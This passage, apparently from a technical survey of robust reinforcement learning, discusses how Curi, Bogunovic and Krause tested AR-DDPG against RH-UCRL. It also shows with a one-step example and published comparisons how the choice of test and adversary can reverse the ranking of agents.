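Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) tested AR-DDPG under much harsher conditions in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on six MuJoCo tasks for only 200 episodes, using the noisy formulation with $\alpha=0.3$ and five runs per task. They then froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it for another 200 episodes.

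The paper's own method, RH-UCRL, mostly achieved higher worst-case rewards than AR-DDPG and the other baselines, although the paper shows the scores only in plots. The conditions were unfavourable to AR-DDPG. The 200 episodes amount to at most 200,000 steps at the usual limit of 1000 per episode, a fifth of the million that Nie and colleagues used. The adversary was also stronger than at $\alpha=0.2$, where the NR-MDP agents of 2019 had failed to learn anything useful on Hopper. The experiment therefore gives little information about how AR-DDPG performs at its recommended adversary strength.

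RH-UCRL also trains against an action adversary in this experiment, but it learns a model of the robot first. Where the model is uncertain, the agent plans as though the outcome will be favourable and the adversary as though it will be unfavourable, so both try actions whose effects they know little about. Curi and colleagues report that the resulting policies often did better without an adversary than those of non-robust algorithms, which they attribute to better exploration. This finding is the closest to independent support for the 2019 claim, but it also covers experiments with outside forces and altered masses. In the noisy action experiment, they report that the non-robust version of their method performed well on average but had an extreme drop in the worst case.

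Curi and colleagues also tested the probabilistic formulation on a pendulum that has to swing up from hanging straight down. AR-DDPG never learned to do it, which they attribute to too little exploration. On Hopper in 2019, the adversary alone had seemed to provide enough exploration, but this can't be true in general. The reward is already low while the pendulum hangs, so an adversary trained to minimize reward gains nothing by causing the movements from which the agent could learn.

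### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The ranking of agents can depend on the test even when they are perfectly trained. Suppose an episode lasts one step and the reward has the same narrow and broad peaks as in the regularisation example: $1-50d^2$ at distance $d$ from a command of 0.8, and $0.9-5d^2$ at distance $d$ from a command of 0.2. The reward is zero where both formulas are negative. One agent always chooses the top of the narrow peak, and another always chooses the top of the broad one.

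| Test | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---:|---:|
| No interference | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Random noise of up to 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Worst noise of up to 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Worst action replaces the command 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Motor delivers 90% of the command | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Random noise is usually smaller than its limit, so it lowers the reward at the narrow peak much less than the worst noise does. The width of a peak makes no difference under replacement, because the replacing action can be anywhere. The weak motor acts like an 11% heavier point mass. It shifts large commands more than small ones, so the reward at the narrow peak falls partly because that peak happens to lie at 0.8. If the positions were swapped, the reward would be 0.98 at the narrow peak and 0.87 at the broad one.

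In the published comparisons, the ranking of agents also reverses depending on how they are tested or scored. In a 2025 comparison on Walker2d, TD3 did much better than the action-robust agents under both kinds of random noise, but the action-robust agents had the higher average under both optimised attacks. In the benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, the ranking on Ant reverses when the same agents, on the same altered robots, are scored by their worst case instead of their average.

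A method can also compare differently with a baseline under changed masses than under optimised attacks. In 2023, Reddi and colleagues used both tests on agents trained against outside forces in 15 MuJoCo problems. Agents trained with the method of Pinto and colleagues scored on average about 6% lower than SAC, a non-robust baseline, when facing a newly trained adversary. They scored on average 10% higher than SAC when properties such as mass and friction were changed and there was no adversary, so reporting only one of these tests would give a misleading picture of the method.

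Results under optimised attacks also depend on which adversary is used. Zouitine and colleagues tested their NR-MDP agents against the adversaries they had trained with, and warn against using those scores to rank methods, because different methods limit their adversaries differently. The agent has also had millions of steps to adapt to that adversary. In experiments with outside forces, Curi and colleagues found that agents trained with two of the methods could balance a pendulum against their training adversary but not against a new one. Training a new adversary against the frozen agent is a better test, but if that adversary learns poorly in its 200 episodes, the agent will look more robust than it is.
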